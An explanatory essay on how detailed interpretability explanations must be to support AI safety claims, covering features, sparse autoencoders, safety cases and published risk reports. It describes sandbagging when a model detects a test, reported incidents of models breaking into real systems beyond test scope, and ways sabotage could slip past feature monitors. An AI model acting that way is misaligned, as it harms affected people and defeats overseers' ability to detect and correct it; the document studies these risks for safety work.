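# How detailed an explanation of an AI model must be to support a safety claim

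## What does it mean to describe a model at a level of detail?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. It uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn a piece of text into a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers choose the form of the arithmetic and the training data. Training then adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model answers a chemistry question or refuses a request, so people who audit such models for deception, hidden goals or dangerous knowledge have to study the model after it is trained. They can observe its behavior, and they can use methods from the field of interpretability to examine how it works inside.

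The same model can be described as a table of numbers, a collection of recognisable properties that it responds to, or a small algorithm. A sentence like "it wants to please the user" may also be true of it. The *grain* of a description is the amount of detail it keeps. A list of individual weights is fine-grained, while a few variables or a sentence are coarse. A safety claim has to rest on a description at some grain, but a very fine description may be impossible to check, and a very coarse one may misstate what the model does.

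### The parts inside

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular text into a prediction, so they change with every input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, activations pass through a stack of layers along a shared channel called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the encoded input plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention heads mostly move information between positions in the text. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position, and their hidden units are what researchers usually mean by *neurons*.

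A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that represents a recognisable property of the input or of the model's state, such as "this text is in French". A direction gives each activation a fixed weight, which can be large, small or negative, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the feature is present. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain with some justification that researchers use the word both for the thing inside the network and for the property in the world. Finding a direction that has an effect does not establish what it represents.

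One reason to describe a model in terms of directions rather than neurons is that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In the best-known case, a neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. This is called polysemanticity, and the leading explanation has been *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. On a flat sheet of paper, only two arrows can be at right angles, and a third must lean towards one of them. A space of several thousand dimensions has room for a huge number of arrows that are almost at right angles, and interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, since neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each feature separately.

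If superposition is right, researchers need a way to separate the features. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. SAEs have produced lists of millions of features, many of them much easier to interpret than single neurons. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that using an SAE assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time. The list also depends on the experimenter's choices. Different settings produce more or fewer features, and a single feature in one list splits into several narrower ones in another.

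In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, and found it adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about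 the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

An explanation built from readable units can still be long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of an open model they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted under the handle inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models, allowing the same increase in error. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, the number of neurons needed for each token rises with model size, even though the share falls. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

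A list of features or neurons identifies only a model's parts. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that a researcher believes carries out a particular computation. The standard example concerns a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its attention heads locate an earlier "A", working with others that attend to whatever came after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that even this circuit covers only part of the computation from input to output. It doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it gets from the attended token to the prediction.

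### A toy model at four grains

Suppose a language model answers questions correctly except when a question is about chemistry (C) and the model takes the setting to be a test (T). T is a fact about the model's internal state, so it is false if the model fails to recognise a test and true if the model mistakes ordinary use for one.

The part of the network responsible can shrink to something that fits on a page. Two activations, a₁ and a₂, carry two features. The chemistry feature adds 0.6 to a₁ and 0.8 to a₂. The test feature adds 0.8 to a₁ and takes 0.6 away from a₂. A single neuron then computes

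h = max(0, 1.4a₁ + 0.2a₂ − 1).

The right answer always scores 1, the wrong answer scores 2h, and the model gives whichever scores higher.

| Chemistry (C) | Taken for a test (T) | a₁, a₂ | h | Score of wrong answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | right |
| yes | no | 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | right |
| no | yes | 0.8, −0.6 | 0 | 0 | right |
| yes | yes | 1.4, 0.2 | 1 | 2 | wrong |

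Here a₁ is polysemantic because it rises for both chemistry and tests. There is no superposition, though, because the two features fit at right angles in two dimensions. A third feature would have to overlap with them.

The toy model also shows what the two most common tools can establish. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. A probe that predicts a test whenever a₁ exceeds 0.7 gets all four rows right. If we delete the neuron h, the model stops making errors, but the probe works exactly as well as before, because the activations still contain the information about tests even though nothing uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond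 does not represent the word.

*Ablation* means removing or zeroing a part of the model to see what changes. When the test feature's contribution is removed from the bottom row, the activations drop back to 0.6 and 0.8, h falls to zero, and the right answer returns. This is evidence that the model uses the feature, which the probe could not provide. Zeroing all of a₁ also restores the right answer, but a₁ carries both features, so an auditor who tried only that would know that something in a₁ mattered but not whether it was the chemistry or the test. Patching, a sharper experiment, copies activations from one run into another. Adding the test feature to an everyday chemistry question should produce a wrong answer, and in the toy model it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who adapt Harding's criteria, call a pattern of activations a representation only if there is evidence that the information is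 present, that the model uses it, and that an intervention can make the model mistake one kind of input for another.

With that in hand, here is the same behaviour at four grains.

A description at the level of **weights** lists the numbers themselves, which here are 1.4, 0.2, −1 and 2. A real model has billions. The list leaves nothing out, and anyone with a computer can run it to get the exact output for any input. But nothing in it refers to chemistry or tests. The 1.4 is the sum of 0.6 and 0.8, but nobody would guess that from the total. Millière and Buckner argue that one could in principle write out a complete mathematical description of a language model as a single enormous function, but that it would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a specific context.

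A description at the level of **features** might be "The model has a chemistry feature and a test feature." This keeps the distinctions the model makes but omits the arithmetic and how the features combine. The second omission is serious, because a model that errs on chemistry *or* on tests has the same two features, and so does the harmless model with the neuron deleted. It is harder to determine whether a feature inventory, a list meant to contain every feature, could at least show that something is missing. A circuit adds the connections: both features feed one neuron, which fires only when both are present and raises the score of the wrong answer.

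The variable **"T and C"** replaces the neuron, the weights and the scores with a single yes-or-no quantity. It keeps what decides whether the answer is wrong, but omits where in the network this happens and by how much. This works as long as each feature is simply on or off. But if a very dense piece of chemistry, with no sign of a test, drove the chemistry feature to 2, then a₁ would be 1.2, a₂ would be 1.6, h would be 1, and the model would err even though "T and C" is false. Causal abstraction, a formal standard for when such a simplification is legitimate, requires interventions on the simple model to have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

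**The purpose.** "The model underperforms on purpose to look weak" is the coarsest of the four descriptions in that it no longer mentions chemistry or tests. But it also implies that the model would fail virology tests if looking weak there served the same purpose, and that the errors would stop where looking weak brought no advantage. The table contains no evidence for or against either prediction. The same weights could have come from training data in which exam-style chemistry questions happened to have wrong answers. In that case, the description of purpose would be false, while the other three would still be true. So a coarser description sometimes adds claims as well as leaving out detail.

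### Which detail belongs in an explanation

The best-known scheme of levels is the neuroscientist David Marr's, which dates from 1982 and distinguishes three ways of analysing anything that processes information. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes how those steps are physically realised. In the toy model, the weights belong to the implementation level, while the circuit and "T and C" belong to the algorithmic level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows that a computational-level analysis can predict a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Language models learn to predict likely text, so they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood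 ought not to matter. When GPT-4 had to count letters, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent if the answer was 29. The sentence about looking weak is harder to place in Marr's scheme. It resembles a computational-level account, but it assumes that the model has a purpose of its own, which is a further hypothesis, whereas Ku and colleagues reason from an objective that developers chose and know.

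Two networks can also be alike at one level of detail and different at another. Earlier studies of small networks that learn modular addition (adding hours on a clock face) disagreed about whether such networks all learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of this disagreement to comparisons that mixed levels. It finds that the networks use different circuits to implement the same abstract algorithm.

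Marr's scheme classifies descriptions but gives no way to choose between them. Philosophers of causation use *proportionality* to choose: a cause should be described in enough detail to make the difference to the effect, and no more. The standard example, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992, is a pigeon named Sophie who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Because it was scarlet" is too narrow, since she would also have pecked at a crimson target. "Because it had some colour or other" is too broad, since she ignores blue ones. "Because it was red" is proportional. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes the idea precise: one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Redness screens off scarletness in this way, but being coloured does not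 screen off redness. In the toy model, "it erred because a₁ was 1.4 and a₂ was 0.2" is too narrow, since it would also have erred at 1.3 and 0.2. "It erred because the question was about chemistry" is too broad, and "T and C" is proportional.

Proportionality works better as a guide than as a law. Critics object that an over-specific cause is still a cause, and Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, largely agrees. He distinguishes claims that are false because they assert a dependence that does not exist from claims that are incomplete, to some degree, because they omit one that does. Saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet is only incomplete. An auditor who reports that "the model fails at chemistry" makes a false claim about its everyday use, while one who reports the exact activations makes a true claim that gives little help with the next case. How much an omission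 matters depends on who is asking. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) retells the pigeon story with a listener who has a decision to make, and treats the better explanation as the one that serves that decision. For a keeper who owns only scarlet targets, "scarlet" is as useful an answer as "red".

### Faithful and verifiable

An explanation is *faithful* when it matches the model's computation as well as its outputs on tested inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. Suppose that every test in an auditor's collection opens with the words "Exam question". The rule "it errs on chemistry questions that open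 with those words" then fits every output in the collection, but it is unfaithful because the model responds to T, which can be true without those words. A test with a different opening would expose the rule, but the collection has none.

A claim is *verifiable* when some feasible procedure could confirm or refute it. This is stricter than falsifiability, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi include in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, because an audit can't use a test that would take longer than the age of the universe. "It errs when T and C" is verifiable by the ablation and patching experiments above. "Nothing in these billions of weights ever makes the model err on purpose" is a meaningful claim, but no one knows a procedure that would settle it.

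Neither property guarantees the other. The full list of weights is as faithful as a description can be, but we mostly can't draw the safety claims we want from it. The rule about "Exam question" is easy to test but wrong about the mechanism. A coarser description isn't always easier to check either, since the sentence about purpose is the coarsest of the four and probably the hardest to test. Even experts working on small networks can make mistakes here. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. At most one of the explanations can be faithful, and the usual checks had not shown which.

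A safety audit needs an explanation that captures the model's mechanism and that outsiders can check. The audit has to support claims about situations that nobody has run, such as next month's users or a test that the model does not distinguish from ordinary use. An explanation that only matches the model's past outputs gives weak support for such claims. One that captures the mechanism gives better support, since the mechanism will still be operating next month. But if outsiders cannot check the explanation, a regulator has only the developer's word that it is faithful, and developers can be honestly mistaken.

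Williams and colleagues argue that there is no privileged way of dividing a network into parts, just as biology doesn't have to choose between cells and organs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a similar maxim by Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Some descriptions are still better than others, because a description at any level of detail can be wrong about the computation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends coarse explanations for the public and regulators and detailed ones for developers. That is sensible advice for writing up a result, but even if a regulator reads only one plain sentence, somebody needs to have tested it at the level of detail it requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead base the level of detail on how the explanation will be used, so a rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while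 a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more precise one.

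## What do safety audits try to show, and how does that fix the detail needed?

Most safety claims about a model take one of four forms, and each form needs different evidence. The claim can be about presence ("a mechanism for X exists"), cause ("it did X because of Y"), absence ("nothing in it does X") or disposition ("it would never do X under conditions D"). A *disposition* is what a model would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. The toy chemistry model, which gets chemistry questions wrong when it classifies the setting as a test, provides an example of each form.

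| Form | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | "Something in the model makes it fail chemistry tests" | One demonstration, such as adding the test feature to an everyday chemistry question and getting a wrong answer | A search that covers the whole model and finds nothing |
| Cause | "It got this question wrong because it took the setting to be a test" | Removing the test feature, and nothing else, restores the right answer | The error survives the removal |
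| Absence | "No part of the model lowers its chemistry scores" | A search that covers the whole model and finds nothing | One such part |
| Disposition | "It would never get chemistry wrong in everyday use" | Tests, or an argument from the mechanism, that reach every everyday situation | One wrong answer in everyday use |

### One example or full coverage

Evidence that a behaviour is present refutes the claim that it is absent, and vice versa, but presence is easier to show. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. One such run would have been enough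 to show that the model can do this and to refute any claim that it never would, without anyone examining its activations.

The transcripts don't identify a mechanism, though. To claim that one exists, an auditor would have to find the part responsible and show by patching that it produces the behaviour, but wouldn't need to explain the rest of the network.

A claim that something is absent from a model depends on *coverage*, the share of the model's computation, or of its possible inputs, that an analysis has examined. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and that these contained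 a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no further cases as severe. This result is good support for a claim about those transcripts but much weaker support for a claim about the models, because the inputs a model might receive are, for practical purposes, unlimited.

Ruling out rare failures by testing takes many clean runs. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, which is roughly the highest failure rate that n clean runs would not rule out. If all 43 of AISI's runs had been clean, a failure rate of 7 percent would still have been possible. Lowering this limit to one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and the limit holds only if the tests resemble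 real use and the auditor recognises every failure.

Auditors do miss failures. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an exercise with three models deliberately made into saboteurs. An automated auditing agent exposed one on its own, but catching the other two took evidence from a person who read the most suspicious transcripts. Three models are too few to estimate the agent's miss rate well, but suppose it misses two in three saboteurs and never raises a false alarm. If a new model had a 10 percent chance of being a saboteur before the audit, it would still have about a 7 percent chance after the agent reported nothing.

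Claims about causes need a different kind of detail, because the explanation must distinguish between rival causes. For example, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic attributed the July incidents to a misconfigured test environment rather than to misaligned goals. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

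Without the misconfiguration, the models could not have reached the real systems, so it passes the simplest test of a cause. But the incidents would also not have happened if the models had stopped when they found themselves on somebody else's computer. The AISI case helps to separate the two explanations, because the testers had deliberately switched on internet access and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions without any misconfiguration. It is harder to tell whether "motivated reasoning" is the right name for what went wrong inside the models. To settle that, someone would have to intervene only on whatever carries that reasoning.

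A claim about a model's disposition can be true even when the matching claim of absence is false. The toy model contains a mechanism for getting chemistry wrong, which might never have caused an error in everyday use. It would cause one on the very dense chemistry question, and we can find that error from the formula for h but not from the four tested cases. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes a more general argument, drawn from the older field of dependable computing. It argues that testing alone cannot give very high confidence, so assurance requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design and operation. This requirement is awkward for a language model because training, rather than an engineer, produced most of its internal design.

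### A safety case built on features

Developers combine such claims in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The practice entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that most safety cases for advanced AI have a weaker structure than the ones they imitate, because they treat a model as safe if its developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument. In terms of the four forms, AI developers tend to offer an unsuccessful search for problems as proof of absence.

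*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) was an early attempt to do better. ASL-4 was a tier in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by acting on their own. One sketch was based on limiting what a possibly hostile model could do, another on examining whether training rewards deception, and the third, which is the relevant one here, on interpretability.

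In outline, researchers use a sparse autoencoder or a similar method to learn a large list of features, then pick out two groups. *Features of high concern* represent things like the intention to carry out a harmful plan, and should almost never be active in legitimate use. If they activate more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. *Features of medium concern* are a problem only in some contexts. For instance, a deception feature should be active when a user asks the model to play a dishonest car salesman. Researchers also adjust features directly (steering) to see whether the model behaves differently when it represents its situation as a test.

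The central claim is that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering this monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session. This disposition has extremely wide conditions, because it covers every route to sabotage, including ones nobody has thought of. The evidence comes largely from ablation in *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. If switching off a feature stops a model organism from committing sabotage, the feature was necessary for the sabotage in that organism. To test the whole method, a red team tries to build a misaligned model that gets past it.

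One reader of the sketch objected that ablation can't establish so strong a claim. Some unknown combination of features might also produce sabotage, researchers might have missed a relevant feature, or the cause might not be well described as a "feature". The reader also expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, since a more capable model can find more ways to do harm.

The toy model supports the objection. Ablation identifies the test feature as necessary for the error, so an auditor might reasonably decide to monitor it. But the model would still answer the very dense chemistry question wrongly, without triggering the monitor.

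Another reader thought the evidence could still be quite useful. If researchers found, with very little tuning on the test cases, that the same feature was necessary for every act of sabotage across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, this reader would be more than about 80 percent confident of catching any particular attempt. That would cut the risk at least fivefold if a catch led to convincing proof and a shutdown. But the reader doubted that anyone would find such a feature, and worried about false alarms. An 80 percent chance of catching an attempt would make a valuable monitor, but it falls far short of supporting a "could not" claim. Further attempts would not raise the chance of a catch much if the monitor missed them all for the same reason.

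Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, raised a more practical problem. Features of high concern are hard to find because, by design, they are hardly ever active in normal use, and both sparse autoencoders and automated labelling need inputs on which a feature occurs. Goldowsky-Dill considered learning the features from an earlier version of the model, before safety training, or from transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write, but researchers would have to hope that the features carry over. They could also instruct the model to behave badly, but a safe model ought to refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to. Features of medium concern are easier to find. For example, a model lies harmlessly in party games, and researchers could check whether the same feature is active when the model describes code containing a hidden backdoor as safe. Goldowsky-Dill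 concluded that such methods might make it likely that features transfer to real use, but that high confidence would be difficult to reach.

Grosse agreed that this was an open problem and suggested that single features might be the wrong unit. A circuit or a rule over several features might indicate harmful intent more reliably. For example, a rule could raise an alarm when a feature for intending a harmful plan is active and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not. Grosse thought the rest of the argument would work much as before.

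This exception reduces false alarms from novelists, but a model that planned real sabotage in the voice of a character would also satisfy it. A more elaborate rule also doesn't support the claim that *every* route to sabotage passes through the monitor, and the objection about unknown combinations applies to that claim. Another reader pointed out that any classifier with a good record on the model organisms could replace the features. That suggests the case depends less on understanding the model than on how often a detector succeeds and whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Grosse acknowledged that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk."

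### What published risk reports rest on

Anthropic's later reports on real models differ considerably. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of sabotage, which they defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They called it a "risk report" because they were not claiming to have met a fixed safety standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed drafts and obtained further non-public evidence. METR (2025) doubted some of the arguments but accepted the overall risk estimate.

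*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the team's earlier, tidier plan to use three largely independent arguments: the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it does not intend any, and the developer would stop it if it tried. The plan was appealing because, if each argument had a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be only 1 in 8,000.

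None of the pillars was strong enough. The argument from capability had become doubtful because current models, without monitoring, can already do "a lot of quite scary things". The argument from intentions came close, as Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malice, but he could not rule out that some rare context would make a model act out of character. For control, the developers knew what was needed but had not built all of the infrastructure.

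The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights, and defended a few dozen small claims relevant to them. Much of the work was asking who would notice if a model did something odd, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. A file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking turned out to matter for two or three of the pathways, and even the most detailed description of the network would not have revealed it.

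The safety argument was weak for some pathways. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* singles out the possibility that a model leaks information to damage its developer. The report rated this as easy for the model to do, and relied on only moderate evidence that the model was not inclined to do it and on weak monitoring.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about the model Claude Mythos Preview, divided its evidence into whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. To support the claim that the model had good intentions, Anthropic argued partly from its experience with earlier models. Those models had been too poor at concealment to hide dangerous goals through months of heavy use, and no warning signs had appeared, so Anthropic reasoned that its training methods probably do not produce such goals.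 It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases. It also acknowledged that the argument would not cover a model that did nothing suspicious because it had decided it must not be caught. In this part of the case, Anthropic briefly mentioned evidence from inside the networks, saying that a "limited amount" of it on recent models was further reassurance. Overall, it concluded that the risk was very low but higher than for previous models.

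The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, set out its argument more formally. It defends eight numbered claims, among them "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". *Misalignment* here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and it is pervasive if it appears across a wide range of inputs. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), which walks through the argument, points out that many of the later claims depend on the first, which is that the models are unlikely to be good at covertly undermining oversight. If that is true, the lack of observed sabotage is evidence that there is little to observe, but if it is false, several reassuring findings lose their value as evidence at once. Three independent arguments that each had a 1 in 20 chance of failing would all fail about once in 8,000 times, but if they share an assumption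 with a 1 in 20 chance of being false, they can all fail together about once in 20 times. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities first among the report's limitations.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal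 version of the report, without new tests of the models. Its reasoning should still worry anyone who hopes to reuse the argument for later models, because the case depends mainly on limited capabilities, and models are becoming more capable.

Outsiders also have trouble checking claims in this form. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or refute. The numbered claims from August are a step towards such claims, but it is hard to say what observation would contradict "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

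### Near-complete understanding or useful tools

Interpretability has so far played a small part in these reports, and researchers disagree about what would give it a larger one. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, have argued for something close to complete understanding. Olah has long hoped that if researchers could list everything a model represents, they could make statements about all of it, including that something dangerous is absent. In a 2025 essay, Amodei compared the goal to a brain scan that would have a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power.

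Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up that aim in 2025, partly because sparse autoencoders had done worse than hoped on practical tasks. In its "pragmatic" approach, the team starts with a specific safety problem and tries the simplest method that might work, such as a probe. It then measures success on a proxy task, a test with a known answer that stands in for the real problem. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and "ambitious" interpretability as two of the field's main research orientations.

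For claims of presence and cause, the pragmatic side seems to have the stronger argument. An auditor can find a planted flaw and show by intervention that it produces the behaviour without explaining the rest of the network. Tools that explain only part of a network can also strengthen a risk report in its current form. Bowman says that writing the 2025 report made it clear that an interpretability method the team had not been prioritising could make part of the case much stronger.

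The ambitious programme has its best argument when an audit tries to show that a flaw is absent. A partial tool that finds nothing may have missed something, and a tool that does well on planted flaws may not do as well on flaws that arise by themselves. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems. A developer may be able to accept that uncertainty while a model is too weak to do much harm, but METR's review suggests that the case for safety already depends mostly on that weakness.

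Understanding a model gives little of this benefit until the understanding is very nearly complete. Explaining 99 percent of a model's computation does not provide 99 percent of a guarantee, because a mechanism that operates once in a million conversations could easily be in the remaining 1 percent. Nanda has argued that interpretability is unlikely to provide high reliability by itself and should be one of several imperfect defences. Anthropic's risk reports are consistent with this view, but accepting it means giving up the kind of claim that Olah hoped to make.

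Whether that hope is realistic is partly an empirical question, and opinion has shifted back and forth. *The Story So Far* (2026) says researchers gave up looking for a single technique that would amount to understanding a model, but it also describes the field as exciting again. Recent evidence that most neurons have one main job is encouraging for the ambitious side. But larger models use more neurons for each token, and a claim that something is absent from the model would have to account for all of them.

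## Can a full list of a model's features show that a dangerous one is missing?

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah co-wrote, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave an early and careful statement of his hope of proving a danger absent. They wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, but they knew of no method that could show it. The most promising route they could see was to list every feature. An auditor with such a list could make statements about every feature in the model and use them to rule out whole types of circuit. The list would also help with dangers nobody had thought to look for, because the auditor would go through everything the model represents instead of searching for a particular danger.

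In a network without superposition, an auditor could list every feature by listing the neurons, since each feature would correspond to one. "Toy Models of Superposition" shows that small networks need not work this way. The obvious method of computing an absolute value takes two neurons per input, one for positive numbers and one for negative, but a network with 40 neurons learned to compute absolute values for more than 40 inputs, provided that few of them were non-zero at the same time. Superposition also prevents an auditor from finding features one at a time and subtracting each before looking for the next, because the features' directions overlap and each subtraction damages other features.

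Elhage and colleagues qualified their own argument by noting that any model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour, so an auditor shouldn't really want a list without a "deceptive behavior" feature. A model that can spot a phishing email, for example, has to represent deception somehow. They suggested claiming instead that none of the deception features takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. Similarly, deleting the toy chemistry model's one neuron makes it harmless, but it still has the test feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features for lying and power-seeking in one of Anthropic's production models, and they warned in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

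The corrected claim is more useful than the original but much harder to support. The list must contain every feature the model uses, and the labels must identify every feature relevant to deception, including any that seem harmless. The auditor also needs a full map of circuits X, Y and Z that covers inputs nobody has tried. Even then, some features could be harmful only in combination.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its list

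Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. For each token, an SAE takes the vector of activations x and computes an activation fᵢ for every feature on its list, which is either zero or positive. It then rebuilds x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the offset, the directions and the rule for computing each fᵢ so as to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

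‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes the use of features, which keeps most of them at zero. The constant λ (5 in this work) sets the strength of the penalty.

Nothing in this loss refers to meaning, let alone danger. A feature gets onto the list only by lowering the average, and a simple case shows how much rarity counts against it. Suppose a feature has strength a, occurs on a fraction r of tokens and overlaps with nothing else, and that its direction has length 1. If the SAE has no slot for it, the loss is a² each time it occurs. If the SAE has a slot, the best setting is f = a − λ/2, and the loss falls to λa − λ²/4. The average saving from the slot is therefore

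r(a − λ/2)²,

as long as a is greater than λ/2. A weaker feature isn't worth encoding at all.

Learning a feature that occurs on one token in a million reduces an SAE's total reconstruction error 10,000 times less than learning an equally strong one that occurs on one token in a hundred. When a dictionary (the usual name for an SAE's list of features) has too few slots for every feature, training will tend to fill them with common features, or narrower versions of common features, before rare ones. A rare feature therefore needs a large dictionary. It also needs a lot of data because, as Goldowsky-Dill pointed out, an SAE can't learn a feature from text in which it never occurs. Elhage and colleagues used themselves as an example of rare features. Language models know about several of them, though their names presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens. A model's intention to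 mislead its developers could easily be rarer than that in the text an auditor collects.

The compute needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so training one with ten times as many features on ten times as much text takes a hundred times as much compute.

### What the lists leave out

The three dictionaries had slots for about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 2 percent of the slots in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million working features in the largest dictionary and 2.7 million in the middle one, so the largest had about eight times as many slots but only about four times as many working features. Some of the dead slots may still represent real features, because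 a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37 percent chance of not occurring in a sample of that size.

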